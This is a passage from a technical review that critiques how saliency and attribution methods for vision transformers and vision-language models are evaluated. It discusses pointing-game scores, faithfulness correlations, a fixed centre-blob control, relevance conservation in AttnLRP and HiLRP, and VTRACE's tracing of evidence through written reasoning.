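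The benchmark's explanation is more convincing because it is based on a measurement, although that measurement covers only 20 images and doesn't prove that flatness causes the failure. The researchers also point out that every cell in EfficientViT receives information from the whole image. A cell's position may therefore not show where its evidence came from, and Grad-CAM could correctly identify the cells that mattered but still highlight the wrong pixels.

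The papers also report different sample sizes, 1,000 images in the benchmark and 100 in *HiLRP*'s full comparison. Yet on the eight networks they share, their pointing scores are identical to two decimals for every method except GradientSHAP (a relative of integrated gradients) and AttnLRP. The sample size matters for Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2. With 1,000 images, that is clearly below the 0.61 of a random point, but with 100 the difference could easily be due to chance. Either way, the papers don't independently confirm each other.

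### A faithfulness score that detects almost nothing

The benchmark also measured faithfulness correlation. This test alters a random set of input values, then records the sum of their saliency scores and the change in the network's output. It repeats this 20 times per image and correlates the sums with the output changes. A faithful map should give a high correlation.

The averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085. A statistical test across the eight networks found no evidence that any method did consistently better than another (p = 0.57). A second faithfulness score came closer to showing a difference between methods, but Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT.

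*HiLRP* explains the near-zero correlations by the robustness of modern transformers, whose output hardly changes when part of the image is missing. A simpler explanation is that each run altered only 224 values, less than half a percent of the image. Within one method and network, the correlations for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, as would be expected from correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. Removal tests can work on a vision transformer. Chefer and colleagues removed far more of the image, and their test separated the methods on ViT-B/16 widely, with results ranging from 17.0% to 41.9%.

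If the score were pure noise, its averages should stay within about 0.02 of zero for 1,000 images and within about 0.06 for 100 images. The reported range is wider than both. Either the averages cover fewer images than stated, or the score reflects a real effect whose sign changes from one network to the next.

### A blob that never sees the image

*HiLRP* includes a control that should be routine, a fixed bright blob in the centre of the frame that depends on neither the image nor the network. On ImageNet-S, the blob had higher average precision and overlap with the objects than every attribution method, and it also saturated the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues had scored the image centre in the pointing game in 2016, but the better methods beat it in their tests.

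Without such a control, new localization scores are hard to interpret. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) reports the highest overlap in its ImageNet comparison, 0.54, for a method that also marks evidence against a class. The method's maps covered 93% of the object on average, so an overlap of 0.54 implies that they also marked a good deal of background. Schinagl and colleagues take their explainer's overlap with ImageNet masks as confirmation that its maps reflect where objects are. The maps may well do so, but overlap is easy to achieve when objects are centred.

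*HiLRP* gives a second warning, about relevance. It applies AttnLRP to five networks for which AttnLRP lacks some of the rules, and uses the ordinary gradient for those steps. The table compares the pointing score with the ratio of total relevance at the pixels to the class score, which would be 1 if relevance were conserved exactly.

| Network | AttnLRP, pointing | AttnLRP, total | HiLRP, pointing | HiLRP, total |
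|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The stand-in for normalization shows how a map that sums to zero can still have a good pointing score. Its map, (0.22, −0.22), has its highest value at x₁, so it scores a hit if x₁ lies on the object.

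Values that add up to zero are not shares of the class score, but their order could still be right. Plain gradients don't add up to the score either. The researchers checked the order for other methods against Shapley values for segments of 50 images. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP had a rank correlation of 0.42 with these values and Grad-CAM had 0.08. On Swin and PVT-v2, the two methods were too close to separate. The comparison left out the collapsed AttnLRP maps, so it doesn't show whether they were worse guides to what the network used.

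*READ* scores maps for video networks on 300 clips with annotated objects and includes controls that ignore the clips' content. It also adds a test that a central blob would fail, which compares each map with the map for a random class. The correlations between the two maps were 0.70 to 0.77 for Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and below 0.06 for READ's own method. Random noise would do equally well on this test, so the comparison is useful only alongside other tests.

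### Models that read images and text

Vision-language models take an image and a question and generate an answer, often after writing out some reasoning. The image patches and the words become tokens in one sequence, so a saliency map has to divide importance between them.

Rollout transfers badly to these models. *AtMan* (2023) found large artefacts on the last two image patches, perhaps because each token can attend only to earlier ones. On photographs with annotated objects, rollout had an average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for the paper's own method. That method changes the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect.

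Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, also report that existing methods rank words and punctuation above the image patches that matter, and miss evidence that reaches the answer through the written reasoning. In one example, the decisive patch, which showed an officer's cap, ranked 164th among 176 patches by its direct contribution to the answer. Following the single strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

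The VTRACE method estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later token, then sums the contributions over all routes to the answer. If a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to the word "badge", which contributes 0.6 to the answer, the patch's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. VTRACE can also give longer routes a different weight. It then rescales the image and text scores according to how much the response's probability falls when it hides all the image tokens or all the text tokens.

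On six sets of visual reasoning problems, VTRACE improved the insertion score by 7.1% and the deletion score by 18.0% over the best earlier method on each set. The rescaling step resembles these tests, since both measure the effect of hiding tokens. But it can't change how the image patches rank against each other, and with image patches alone the gains were still 6.8% and 9.3%. The tests measure whether the response depends on the marked patches, not whether those patches cover an object.

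Saliency maps have matched objects poorly so far. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, and all had overlaps of 0.20 to 0.30 with object masks. The paper attributes the low scores to the maps marking the evidence the model used, which need not fill the object. This may be right, but inaccurate maps would also score this low.
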